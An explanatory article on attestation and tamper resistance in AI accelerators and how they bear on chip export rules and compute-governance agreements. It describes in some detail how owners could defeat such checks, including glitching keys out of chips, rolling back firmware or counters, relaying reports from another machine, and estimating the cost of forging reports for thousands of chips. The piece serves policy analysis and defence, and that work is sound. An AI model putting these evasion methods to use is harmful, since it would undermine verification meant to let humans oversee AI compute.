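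Reaching the maximum took about four weeks on a Winbond chip and six on the others. Macronix confirmed the behaviour but dismissed the attack as impractical, calculating that it would take 680 years at the minimum interval between updates, which works out at one update every five seconds. The researchers sent over a thousand a second, so the chip evidently doesn't enforce the interval. The stronger objection is that every command needs a valid signature, which an attacker can't produce without the session key, but on Winbond chips the attacker can get that key with the glitch.

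The RPMC standard doesn't specify what should happen when a counter reaches its maximum. A similar standard for another type of flash memory requires the chip to refuse further increases. The researchers proposed a clarification to JEDEC in April 2025, but JEDEC has not changed the standard.

Fuses inside the processor are a safer place for a version number, because an attacker can't restore a burnt fuse or intercept its value on the mainboard. The researchers say AMD's fix needs this kind of protection too, since an attacker could otherwise reinstall the older firmware. But a chip has a limited number of fuses, so they suit a version number that rises a few times a year better than a count that changes with every wrong PIN.

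Tying a processor to one flash chip also makes repairs harder. During the research, a faulty supply voltage destroyed the Framework laptop's flash chip. The researchers couldn't just solder in a new chip, because they didn't know the root key and the processor would not accept a different key. Framework, which is known for repairable laptops, said it could only replace the whole mainboard. A manufacturer could offer a way to pair a processor with a new flash chip, but setting a new root key normally starts the counter at zero. Unless the procedure also made the old state and old firmware unusable, an owner could use a repair to restore them.

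## How an AI accelerator reports its firmware, and what policy would rest on it

An AI accelerator can sign reports about its own firmware without a TPM. Most accelerators are GPUs, and Nvidia is the largest maker. According to *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), Nvidia's GPUs have offered protected computing since the Hopper generation in 2023, much as AMD's SEV does on main processors. Cloud customers could then check that a rented GPU and its firmware were genuine before sending it confidential data. Some policy proposals would instead use such reports to check whether a chip's owner is obeying rules about where the chip is and what it does.

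### The GPU's key and firmware

A GPU's attestation key does the same job as a TPM's. The GPU derives this key from identities fixed in its silicon, according to the security study *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), and the key's certificates lead back to Nvidia. Outsiders know little about how well the chip protects the key. The system's only open-source component was part of the driver, which runs on the server's main processor. The researchers experimented where they could and offered informed speculation about the rest.

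The GPU also has its own Secure Boot, which runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. As long as this works, owners can't install their own firmware, and the report mainly shows which of Nvidia's versions is running. If an owner got past the signature check, the measurements could still expose the altered firmware, unless the owner also controlled the code that takes or signs those measurements.

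### One report from request to verdict

The GPU delivers its report using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard that lets the parts of a computer identify themselves to each other. SPDM has commands to fetch a device's certificates, challenge the device to prove that it holds the matching private key, and request signed measurements. Nvidia (2025) lists these commands for its network devices, which use SHA-384 for hashing and a 384-bit elliptic curve for signing. The measurements arrive as a numbered list, so a verifier can compare them one by one without the event log it would need to interpret a TPM's combined value.

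A developer described the process for a Hopper GPU in a post on Nvidia's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* In outline, a report goes through these steps:

1. The verifier generates a nonce.
2. Software on the server passes the nonce to the GPU's driver, which requests signed measurements from a small control processor on the GPU.
3. The GPU returns the signed measurements, and the software also collects the GPU's certificates.
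4. The verifier follows the certificates back to Nvidia's root and checks whether Nvidia has revoked any of them.
5. The verifier checks the signature on the report and the nonce in it.
6. The verifier compares the measurements with Nvidia's reference values for that version of the driver and of the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the GPU.

Nvidia's monitoring service for data centres, Fleet Intelligence, automates this. A program on each server collects the report and sends it to Nvidia's own verifier, which returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia runs the check daily or on demand. The service covers Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. It offers attestation only on the last two, although Hopper GPUs can also sign reports.

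Nvidia publishes the reference values in signed files called Reference Integrity Manifests, which it generates whenever it builds a new VBIOS. According to IETF's *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API*, anyone can download them from a public service, which also has manifests for Nvidia's network cards and switches. PCs have no such database, partly because their firmware comes from many companies. One company writes a GPU's firmware and can publish the hashes with it.

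The forum post's title raises a question about what those hashes cover. The driver loads firmware onto the GPU, but most of the driver runs on the main processor, where the GPU can't reliably check it. If the "driver" measurements cover only that firmware, a match doesn't show that the rest of the driver is unaltered.

To check whether an individual certificate has been revoked, the verifier queries a standard service. Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, which documents the contents of a verdict, lists three possible results: good, revoked and unknown. The verifier sends a nonce with this query too, so that nobody can replay an old "good" after Nvidia has revoked a certificate. The verifier also checks the certificates behind the manifests. This matters when Nvidia finds a flaw in its own firmware, because the flawed version still matches its manifest. The verifier will reject that version only if it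 requires a newer one or if Nvidia revokes the certificate behind the old manifest.

A verifier that prefers not to rely on Nvidia's verdict has limited alternatives. Intel's verification service covers servers with Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs, but it still depends on Nvidia for reference values and revocation status. Nvidia makes the chip, certifies its key, signs its firmware and decides which measurements count as correct. A cloud customer may be comfortable with that, but two governments checking each other's data centres might not be if one of them regards Nvidia as belonging to the other side.

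### Keys that depend on the firmware

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia developed for use inside data-centre chips. It ties the signing key to the firmware, much as Buhren and colleagues proposed for AMD's processors.

Each chip contains a unique secret. At start-up, fixed code in read-only memory derives a permanent identity key from the secret. The code then hashes the first piece of replaceable firmware, combines the hash with the secret to derive a new key, and issues a certificate for that key that includes the hash. Finally, it blocks access to the original secret and starts the firmware, which repeats the process for the next piece. Altered firmware therefore gets a different key and a certificate containing its own hash. An update also changes the key, but the permanent key signs the new key's certificate, so the manufacturer doesn't have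 to issue one.

Nvidia uses certificates of this kind in BlueField-3, a processor that handles a server's network traffic. According to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, one certificate contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first replaceable firmware, and another contains a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards.

As in measured boot, the firmware report can be trusted only if the first code that runs can be. An attacker who made that code use the approved hash could get it to certify altered firmware. Because the design is open, outsiders can search it for mistakes, which they can't do with most of the firmware in Nvidia's GPUs. But they can't easily confirm that a manufacturer built a particular chip to the published design.

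### What a pass leaves open

The measurements cover the GPU's firmware but not the workloads it runs, so a GPU can send the same measurements whether it is training a permitted model or a forbidden one.

| What an inspector might ask | What the GPU's report shows | What else the inspector would need |
|---|---|---|
| Which chip is this? | The chip's certified identity | A list of the chips that ought to report |
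| Which firmware did it start? | Measurements of the firmware | Current reference values and a minimum version |
| What is it computing? | Nothing | Measurements of the software on the server, or records of the GPU's use |
| Where is it? | Nothing | Timed messages or a visit |
| Who is using it? | Nothing | The operator's customer records |
| How many other chips does the owner have? | Nothing | Sales and shipping records |

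Confidential computing can provide some of the missing information about workloads. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes servers that produce two reports, one from the main processor on the software in a customer's virtual machine and one from the GPU. The GPU releases the session keys only after both reports have passed. An inspector who knew the hash of an approved training program could recognise it from these reports. But an ordinary training program has the same hash whichever model and data it loads. The system also encrypts the model, the users' prompts and the output so that the server's operator can't read them, and an inspector couldn't read them either.

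The certificate identifies the chip but not its user, who may be a customer renting it by the hour from another continent. US regulators are addressing this separately, and Nvidia says it is implementing new Commerce Department rules on remote access to chips worldwide.

### Estimating a chip's location

Nvidia's GPUs have no satellite receiver, so the company estimates their location from network delay. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, citing Reuters, reports that Nvidia's tracking software uses the GPU's confidential-computing functions and measures how long messages take to travel between the GPU and Nvidia's servers.

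Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server receives a reply one millisecond after sending a question, the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away, because the signal had to travel there and back. The chip's owner can make it seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer unless something else can produce the reply. Someone with a copy of the chip's key could answer from a computer next to the server while the chip was in another country.

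Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify the country, except near a border, but not the building. Twenty miles corresponds to a round trip of about a third of a millisecond, so the chip's response time has to be very consistent. If it varied as much as that of the firmware TPM Gedela and Yaswanth tested, the chip could be anywhere within about 11,000 kilometres.

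The monitoring software was optional when Nvidia announced it in December 2025. Nvidia described a read-only service that customers would install themselves, and said its GPUs had no kill switches, back doors or hardware for tracking. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, so that they can verify the identity and location of their GPUs for US export audits. It has given no start date. The service covers more than 100,000 GPUs, fewer than the hundreds of thousands in Nvidia's own cloud.

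A smuggler is unlikely to install the software, but the requirement can reveal when a chip that Nvidia sold to a seemingly honest customer has stopped reporting or never started. A chip may also fail to report because it is broken or switched off, so someone still has to check in person. Nvidia says it will continue to visit customers' sites.

### Rules enforced by the chip

Other proposals would have the chip enforce rules itself. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, proposed that AI chips check their own firmware and require an operating licence that a regulator renews from time to time. It argued that much of the necessary technology was already in chips on the market but would need to be more secure against determined attackers.

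The same month, the research organisation RAND published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), a related study in which Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues examined two mechanisms. With offline licensing, each licence permits a limited amount of computing, and the chip needs a new licence once that amount is used up. With a "fixed set", a chip can exchange data at full speed only with a particular group of other chips, so a buyer can't combine many small purchases into a large supercomputer.

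An owner might avoid such rules by rolling the firmware back to a version without them. If Nvidia added a licence check to its firmware next year, this year's version would still be genuine, and an owner could try to reinstall it. To prevent this, either the chip has to refuse the old version, or a regulator has to require regular signed reports and act when one shows the old version or doesn't arrive. Offline licensing also needs a record of how much of the allowance is left. An owner who could restore an earlier copy of that record, as Werling and colleagues did with the count of wrong PINs, could use the same licence repeatedly.

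Petrie, Aarne and colleagues proposed a more ambitious design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). They would add a separate processor to each accelerator to monitor its use and check compliance with agreed rules. The processor would run open-source software that the parties to an agreement could update. A tamper-resistant enclosure, meant to withstand an owner with tools and time, would protect both chips. This design could provide information about the workload that a firmware report can't. But it requires new hardware, while the main attraction of the simpler schemes is that they could work on chips already in use.

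US Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, plans to introduce a bill in the new year that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

### The Chip Security Act

The US bill closest to passing would require much less. Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to detect smuggling of advanced chips. A version on the website of the House Rules Committee (2025) that August would have required every covered chip to have, before export, a mechanism for verifying its location.

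In June 2026 its lead sponsor in the House offered a more flexible text as an addition to the annual defence bill (Huizenga, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). The text would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism that can reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted them. This could be a message to a trusted server that estimates the chip's location, a periodic inspection of the site, or "periodic attestations". Here, that term means statements from a reliable company, usually an American one, that all its chips are accounted for. The company signs these statements, not the chip, so an exporter might comply without any accelerator reporting its firmware.

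The text does not direct the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, a location check that needs new hardware, or a mechanism that stops a chip outside a permitted area. The department would have a year to issue its rules, and could require companies to report any chip whose location they can't confirm, including cases of attempted tampering. Later it would have to assess how easily owners could defeat the mechanisms and estimate the cost of doing so on a large scale. Researchers have published some attack costs for TPMs and AMD processors, such as the US$195 of parts for faulTPM, and the department would need similar figures for accelerators.

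The bill is not yet law. A House committee voted 42–0 for it, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported on 4 December that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the defence package, and that his was the last approval needed. The day before, in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures under discussion would pass at up to 65%. If the President signs the package this month with the June timetable in it, the rules would be due around the end of 2027.

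### Why supporters want it

The bill's sponsors want to catch chip smuggling and hope that this will allow looser export controls elsewhere. According to the version introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025, if the government can detect diverted chips, it can let more partner countries receive larger shipments with less paperwork. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, sees the matter as part of an AI arms race with the Chinese Communist Party.

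Supporters also argue that the technology exists. Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions that they could of course implement the bill's tracking measures. They put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm Foster's account, but its 30 November announcement makes the account easier to believe.

Remote checks would also be cheap. Nvidia offers Fleet Intelligence free of charge, and it can use attestation to check every enrolled GPU once a day. An inspector would have to travel to each site, find each chip among thousands of similar ones and return later to check that it was still there. With remote checks, regulators could save their visits for sites where chips had stopped reporting or failed a check.

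### Objections from industry and Beijing

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Fleet Intelligence has weakened the claim that they are potentially infeasible. It works on 100,000 GPUs whose operators chose to install it, but it has not been tested against an owner who wants to make it report false results. Tiahrt (2026) argues in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* for a defence bill without provisions that would harm the American AI chip industry.

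Nvidia's strongest objection is that owners would lose control of their chips. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that a kill switch built into a chip would be a permanent flaw beyond the user's control and a gift to hackers, unlike optional software for finding a lost phone. This is a good argument against operating licences, because a hacker who disrupted the licensing system, or a government that withheld renewals in a dispute, could shut down data centres that had broken no rules. It is a weak argument against firmware reports, which give nobody the power to stop a chip.

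Chinese officials suspect that such powers already exist. According to The Decoder, China's cybersecurity agency has questioned Nvidia about possible back doors that would give the United States access to its chips, and Nvidia denies that they exist. The published code of the Fleet Intelligence program lets customers see what it collects, but it doesn't show what the closed firmware on the GPU does. Even without a back door, a foreign government has reason to object to the service, because it sends an American company information about where foreign customers keep their chips and how they use them.

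Location reports could also create false confidence. The June text lets the Commerce Department require notice when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be. An owner who had copied a chip's key could move the chip and keep sending valid reports from the approved site, so the department would receive no notice. If inspectors had stopped visiting sites with perfect records, they would be less likely to find the missing chip than before the law.

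## What the attacks have in common and which carry over to accelerators

The table compares the main attacks described so far. The times exclude the work of inventing each method, so they are roughly how long it takes to repeat an attack.

| Attack | What it broke | Access needed | Cost and time | Does one success reach other devices? | Can a patch repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus sniffing | Secrecy of a disk key in transit | The opened computer | Under US$10 and 43 seconds at best, hours on an unfamiliar model | No | Yes, by encrypting the traffic |
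| TPM reset and replay | Truth of the PCRs | The mainboard, or in some cases only software | About ten minutes | No | Only some of the software versions |
| ROCA | Secrecy of RSA keys | A public key | About $20,000 per TPM key on average in 2017 | No, each key needs its own search | Only with new keys, and sometimes a new chip |
| TPM-Fail | Secrecy of signing keys | An account on the machine or a network connection | Minutes to five hours | No | Yes, but exposed keys need replacing |
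| EUCLEAK | Secrecy of signing keys, shown on a login token and probable for TPMs | The opened device | About €10,000 of equipment, under an hour with the device and a day of analysis | No | Rarely, in products already sold |
| Glitch on AMD server chips | Secrecy of attestation keys | The mainboard | US$42 of parts, up to four hours to prepare, then usually under an hour | Yes, if the verifier accepts any genuine AMD chip | No |
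| Software attack on AMD's Milan chips | Secrecy of attestation keys | Full control of the server, even from a distance | No special equipment | Yes, on the same condition | No, since the attacker can reinstall old firmware |
| faulTPM | All the stored state of a firmware TPM | The mainboard | US$195 of parts, two to three hours | No | No |
| Rollback of TPM state | The count of wrong PINs | The flash chip | A circuit board built around a US$5 microcontroller, up to 40 hours for a four-digit PIN | No | AMD's flaw yes, Winbond's no |

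### Weaknesses that recur

Most of the physical attacks go through wires that anyone who opens the computer can reach. Sniffing uses the wires between the TPM and the processor, the AMD glitches used the wires to the voltage regulator, and the rollback attack used the wires to the flash chip. Encrypting or signing the messages on a wire helps, but it can't stop an attacker from tampering with the power supply.

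Several attacks succeeded because a component didn't confirm that an operation had worked. AMD's firmware accepts an unsigned message that a counter has risen. Some PCs kept waking from sleep after the TPM reported having no state to restore. AMD's read-only boot code can accept a false key after a single well-timed error, which suggests that it doesn't repeat the comparison.

AMD's processors also depend on an ordinary flash chip on the mainboard, which holds their firmware, the public key for checking it and the firmware TPM's state. Encryption and signatures prevent an attacker from forging this data but not from restoring old versions. Buhren and colleagues also used the flash chip's traffic to determine when to lower the voltage.

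Certification missed the flaws behind ROCA, TPM-Fail and EUCLEAK. For AI chips, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests routine audits against standards modelled on FIPS, the US government's standards for cryptographic equipment. Such audits would probably catch some mistakes, but the STMicroelectronics TPM had passed FIPS 140-2 and attackers could still recover its keys by measuring how long it took to sign.

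### Remote and physical attacks

The attacks differ most in whether the attacker needs physical access to the machine. ROCA needs only a public key, TPM-Fail can work over a network, and an administrator can attack a Milan server remotely. The other attacks usually require somebody to open each machine's case and attach something.

Manufacturers can often patch remote flaws but not physical ones, because remote attacks tend to exploit mistakes in replaceable code, while a glitch exploits read-only code and the electrical behaviour of the chip. But software updates could stop sniffing, which is a physical attack, and they don't stop the software attack on Milan.

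A physical attack can also have remote effects, as the stolen AMD keys showed. The owner of a data centre can physically access every machine, so for them physical attacks differ from remote ones mostly in the labour required.

### When the owner is the attacker

Disk encryption protects a laptop's owner from thieves, but a firmware report required by a government or a treaty has to be trustworthy even if the accelerator's owner tries to falsify it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes this as a different threat model, in which the users could be the attackers. It adds that tamper protection may need to be unusually reliable, because secretly evading the rules could bring large economic or military advantages.

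*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for building licence checks into chips, indicates how strong such an attacker might be. It mainly considers a secret project with a $1 billion budget and considerable hardware expertise. Its more ambitious case is a state, which may have helped design or manufacture the chip and may know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography. By comparison, small teams of researchers developed the attacks in the table, mostly with cheap equipment.

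Accelerator makers have already considered part of this problem, because confidential computing is meant to protect a cloud customer's data from the company that runs the server. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that Nvidia's version assumes this company may control the server's software, intercept traffic between the processor and the GPU, install different GPU firmware and remove the GPU altogether. The design does not try to defend against sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe the wiring inside. An ordinary cloud company has little reason to risk its business by attempting such attacks to read a customer's data, but an owner hiding a forbidden project might have a very good reason to attempt them.

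Console makers try to stop owners from running unapproved software, so game consoles offer some evidence of how long a chip can resist attacks by its owner. Microsoft's Xbox One resisted for about 12 years, until Markus Gaasedelen presented a glitching attack on its read-only boot code at a security conference in 2026. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The "Unhackable" Xbox One* reports that the console had no usable debugging connections and inserted random delays to make glitches hard to time. Gaasedelen needed two successful glitches in the same start-up. The first skipped the code that sets up memory protection, and the second made the processor jump to code Gaasedelen had supplied.

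According to Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026), Gaasedelen says nobody can patch the flaw, which affects early models of the console. The hack took twelve years to arrive, a long time compared with the useful life of an AI accelerator, so the case is encouraging for designers. But a state would have more money than a console hacker, might start sooner and would have no reason to present its results at a conference.

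### Without a TPM bus

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs don't need a TPM to sign their firmware reports. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* explains that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs have an internal root of trust, a small processor that starts from read-only memory inside the GPU. Gu and colleagues found evidence that another processor inside the GPU produces the reports, and that only this processor can read the GPU's permanent identity key. An attacker therefore has no external TPM bus to listen to. There is also no separate TPM to reset while the rest of the machine keeps running, so the replay attacks on discrete TPMs have no direct counterpart.

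Some boards have an extra root of trust outside the GPU, a Microchip controller that also checks the firmware on the GPU's internal processor. An attacker might be able to tamper with this controller or its wires, but that shouldn't be enough to get altered firmware accepted, because the GPU makes its own check.

Accelerators still have other exposed wires. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that Nvidia's H100, a Hopper GPU, encrypts its traffic with the main processor but not its own memory or its direct links to other GPUs. The B100, from the Blackwell generation, encrypts both. The GPU's memory is in the same package as the chip, so reaching those wires is difficult and may destroy the GPU. Reading the memory or the links would expose the customer's models and data, but probably not the attestation key.

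Gu and colleagues found a weakness in the H100's communication with its driver. The H100 and driver encrypt the contents of their commands and replies but leave some of the accompanying information unencrypted. An attacker could change that information to repeat, reorder or drop commands. This resembles the trick of hiding a command from a flash chip. The researchers thought the weakness might partly undermine correct execution, but they did not use it to alter a firmware report.

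### Glitching an accelerator

The closest published evidence concerns another kind of Nvidia chip. In *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021), Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues attacked the Tegra X2, which combines a processor with a GPU and is used in some cars' driver-assistance and entertainment systems. The chip's read-only boot code includes a hidden loader that Nvidia uses for testing. Nvidia disables the loader with fuses before selling the chip, and the boot code checks these fuses every time the chip starts.

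The researchers lowered the supply voltage during that check. Their automatic search had its first two successes after about eight hours. Once they knew the timing, they could open the loader in under ten seconds, and usually in under two. They then ran their own code with the highest privileges and copied out the boot code and the keys that decrypt the next stage. An attacker could leave a small circuit in the device to repeat the glitch at every start.

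Nvidia reproduced the experiment and confirmed that the Tegra X2 and earlier chips were vulnerable. It said that all newer Tegra chips had countermeasures, which Bittner and colleagues did not test. Several groups had already used glitches to break the boot protection of the X2's predecessor, the Tegra X1, which is in the Nintendo Switch.

Nobody seems to have published a similar attack on the root of trust in a data-centre GPU. The Tegra result shows that two successive generations of an Nvidia chip had the same kind of weakness as AMD's. It does not show that a similar attack would work on a data-centre GPU, because the Tegra X2 runs its first boot code on an Arm processor, while Hopper's root of trust is a RISC-V processor.

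The lack of a published attack is only weak evidence that the GPUs are safe. Few researchers can afford to ruin data-centre GPUs while they look for the right timing for a glitch, and most of the documentation is not public. The AMD, Tegra and Xbox attacks make it likely that a glitch will eventually work on some accelerator, though this is an inference from other chips.

### Signing code that leaks

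An accelerator's signing code could also leak its key through timing, as TPMs did in TPM-Fail. Nvidia's network devices sign with a 384-bit elliptic curve, and its GPUs presumably do something similar. Suppose the signing time revealed when the secret number k begins with four zero bits, as it did on Intel's firmware TPM. Each such signature would give four bits of information, so recovering a 384-bit key would take at least 96 of them. Only about one signature in 16 would have such a k, so the owner would need at least about 1,500 signed reports, which they could request without opening the server.

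Accelerators may or may not have such a leak. Gu and colleagues found a different timing leak in the H100, where large transfers between the driver and the GPU's control processor take noticeably longer than small ones. That could reveal how much data a customer is moving, but it doesn't involve signing. The closed code is not much of an obstacle to checking for a signing leak, since TPM-Fail found its leaks by timing the TPMs from outside. Anyone who can request reports from a GPU could time it in the same way.

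### Reports from another computer

Relay attacks are a more immediate concern because a GPU's report doesn't show where the GPU is. Researchers have already used a forged processor report to help pass off a report from one computer's GPU as coming from another computer's.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack, which became public in October 2025. The researchers built an interposer for DDR5, the memory in current servers, for under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. Intel's server processors encrypt their memory, but the same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted value. While Intel's signing software works with the secret number k, it reads entries from a table in memory. The researchers recorded the encrypted form of each entry, saw which ones the software read, and so worked out k and the signing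 key from a single signature on a fully updated machine. With the key, they could sign reports for software running unprotected on any computer. They then presented an Nvidia report from a different computer as their own, and passed Nvidia's attestation while running the workload unprotected. They did not extract a key from a GPU. The GPU's report did not help the verifier because the forged processor report no longer tied it to the right machine. Intel (2025) said that such physical attacks remained out of scope. AMD, responding to the same research in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), said it plans no fix for the same reason.

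An attacker could not place the interposer between a GPU and its memory in the same way, because that memory is inside the GPU's package. But an inspector who wants to recognise an approved training program needs the processor's report as well as the GPU's, and an attacker who forged the processor's report could name any program in it.

Other evidence might tie a report to a particular GPU. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes recognising an individual GPU by small differences in the timing of its memory, together with its position on the network. The method needs no special hardware or key from the manufacturer, and it could help a customer notice if a cloud company swapped one GPU for another. It is less likely to convince an inspector, because an owner who controls the server's software might be able to imitate the timings or relay these measurements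 too.

### Old firmware on a GPU

A GPU gets part of its firmware from the server each time it starts. According to Gu and colleagues, the H100's driver normally comes with two signed firmware images and passes them to the GPU, which checks Nvidia's signatures before running them. An owner who installs an old driver therefore also gives the GPU old firmware. The old firmware's signature is still valid, so the GPU can refuse it only if it has a record of the lowest version it may run and that record can't be rolled back.

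The verifier can also reject old versions, since the report identifies the driver and firmware. This works as long as the report is true, which it may not be on AMD's Milan chips.

Nvidia's design may limit the damage from a flaw in old firmware. Gu and colleagues describe how the GPU derives its attestation key from its permanent secret and measurements of its firmware, so old and new firmware would have different keys. An attacker who exploited the old version could sign reports that describe that version, but would need the permanent secret to forge reports for the new one.

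### Ten thousand chips

The faulTPM attack takes three hours per processor, which gives a rough idea of what it might cost to forge reports for a large data centre. Nobody has shown that an accelerator would take the same time, but if it did, extracting the keys of 10,000 chips would take 30,000 hours. Fifteen technicians, each working 2,000 hours a year, could finish in a year. At $100 an hour, their time would cost $3 million, which is 0.3% of the budget of the imaginary secret project in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. Glitching runs largely unattended, so each technician could work on several chips at once.

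*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that even a very capable attacker could not plausibly afford to edit or probe thousands of chips individually. This may be true of laboratory methods that alter a chip's circuits under a microscope, but it isn't true of a glitching attack that takes three hours, and a software attack would take even less time.

An owner may not need all 10,000 keys either. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) discusses agreements based on a compute threshold, an amount of computing above which a violation becomes possible. If 1,000 chips were enough to exceed it, extracting their keys would take 3,000 hours, or a year and a half of work for one person.

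Stealing one key takes much less work. If the verifier accepted that key for many chips, three hours' work would cover the whole data centre. The defence is simple, because every GPU has its own identity certificate and a verifier can detect when the same identity appears twice.

### Glitch detectors and repeated checks

A chip can defend itself against glitches by monitoring its own power supply. Smartcards commonly have circuits for this. Nvidia has patented a design in which parts of a chip with separate power supplies monitor each other and raise an alarm if one supply drops. Bittner and colleagues consider this promising but, like Buhren and colleagues, doubt that it would catch every glitch. They recommend combining detectors with code that still works correctly when an error occurs, for example by repeating important checks.

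Repeated checks can quickly make an attack take much longer. Each of the two Xbox glitches worked about 1% of the time, so both worked in about one start-up in 10,000. At the 1,100 attempts an hour that Buhren and colleagues managed on AMD's servers, success would take about nine hours on average. Needing a third glitch with the same odds would raise the average to 38 days, and a fourth would raise it to about ten years. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes spreading thousands of separate security circuits across a chip, so that an attacker would have to glitch them all.

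The calculation assumes that each glitch succeeds or fails independently, but if several checks share a power supply, one drop in voltage might disturb them all. Thousands of circuits that each check a licence also don't necessarily protect an attestation key, because an attacker needs to extract the key from only one place.

Nvidia also suggested ways to protect chips already in use, such as covering the sensitive parts of the board with hard resin or metal. Bittner and colleagues answered that an attacker could build a different board and move the chip to it. A thief is unlikely to do that, but it is more practical for an owner with thousands of chips, who needs to design the board only once.

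### Fresh keys after an update

An update can give a chip a new key, so that the verifier can reject an old key that was stolen. AMD's versioned keys were meant to work this way, but they failed once attackers could read the base secret.

A key that depends on a hash of the firmware, as Buhren and colleagues proposed, should resist attack better, provided that the chip hides its permanent secret before the attacker's code starts. This can fail, as on the Tegra X2, where the boot code normally blocks access to certain keys before it starts the next stage. The hidden loader runs before that block, so Bittner and colleagues could read the keys.

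Replacing keys therefore works well against software bugs and signing code that leaks keys, but poorly against a glitch in the first few milliseconds of start-up. A chip whose permanent secret has leaked would have to be retired.

### Counting chips

Checking for duplicates requires a list of the chips that should report. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that inspectors count the chips in a data centre and use their unique identifiers to confirm that the right ones are there. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects that relied on processor attestation are responding to their attack in a similar way, by adding checks that a processor is in a known data centre or lists of individual processors that they trust.

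With such a list, the owner can no longer use one stolen key for 10,000 chips. But a duplicate check doesn't detect a copy that replaces the original. If the owner extracts a chip's key and keeps the chip from reporting, the verifier still receives only one report under that identity. The check also fails if verifiers keep separate lists and don't compare them.

The owner could also try to satisfy the verifier without stealing any key, by running the approved firmware during each check and a different version between checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists several ways to detect this. The verifier could send queries at random times and require a quick answer, a secure counter could record each change of firmware, or electricity meters could show whether the chips had run continuously. The rollback attack on TPM state shows why the counter would have to be inside the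 accelerator rather than in a separate chip on the board.

### Enclosures and spot inspections

If a chip can't withstand tampering, an enclosure that shows signs of tampering can make up for it. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), such an enclosure is enough for verification, as long as nobody could tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed. If the chip also has to enforce rules in future, the enclosure must permanently disable it before an attacker gets in, because discovering the break-in later would be too late. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares enclosures that show tampering to the seals of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which let inspectors see evidence of interference.

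Spot inspections work well with such enclosures because the inspector has to find only one altered chip and so doesn't have to examine them all. Suppose an owner has tampered with 100 chips out of 10,000. An inspector who examines 300 chosen at random has about a 95% chance of including at least one of the 100. If the owner has tampered with 1,000, examining 29 gives about the same chance.

The seal has to protect the processor itself. Buhren and colleagues soldered their wires to a mainboard, and EPYC processors sit in sockets. An owner could therefore extract a key on a laboratory board and put the processor back in its server, where an inspector would probably find nothing unusual. For the same reason, a seal on a server's case gives little protection if the owner had the processor before the case was sealed.

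Designers have not yet solved the problem of physical tampering. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* calls for enclosures that can withstand attacks even by states. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the designers expect to wipe a chip's secrets when the enclosure detects an intrusion, but quotes them admitting that "early versions may need to compromise on security".

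An enclosure also can't reveal attacks that never open it, such as timing a GPU's signatures or exploiting a bug in its firmware. To detect these, inspectors would need evidence that doesn't come from the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests comparing the electricity that a data centre draws with what its declared chips should need. That could expose a hall of undeclared chips, but altering a chip's firmware may not change how much power it uses.
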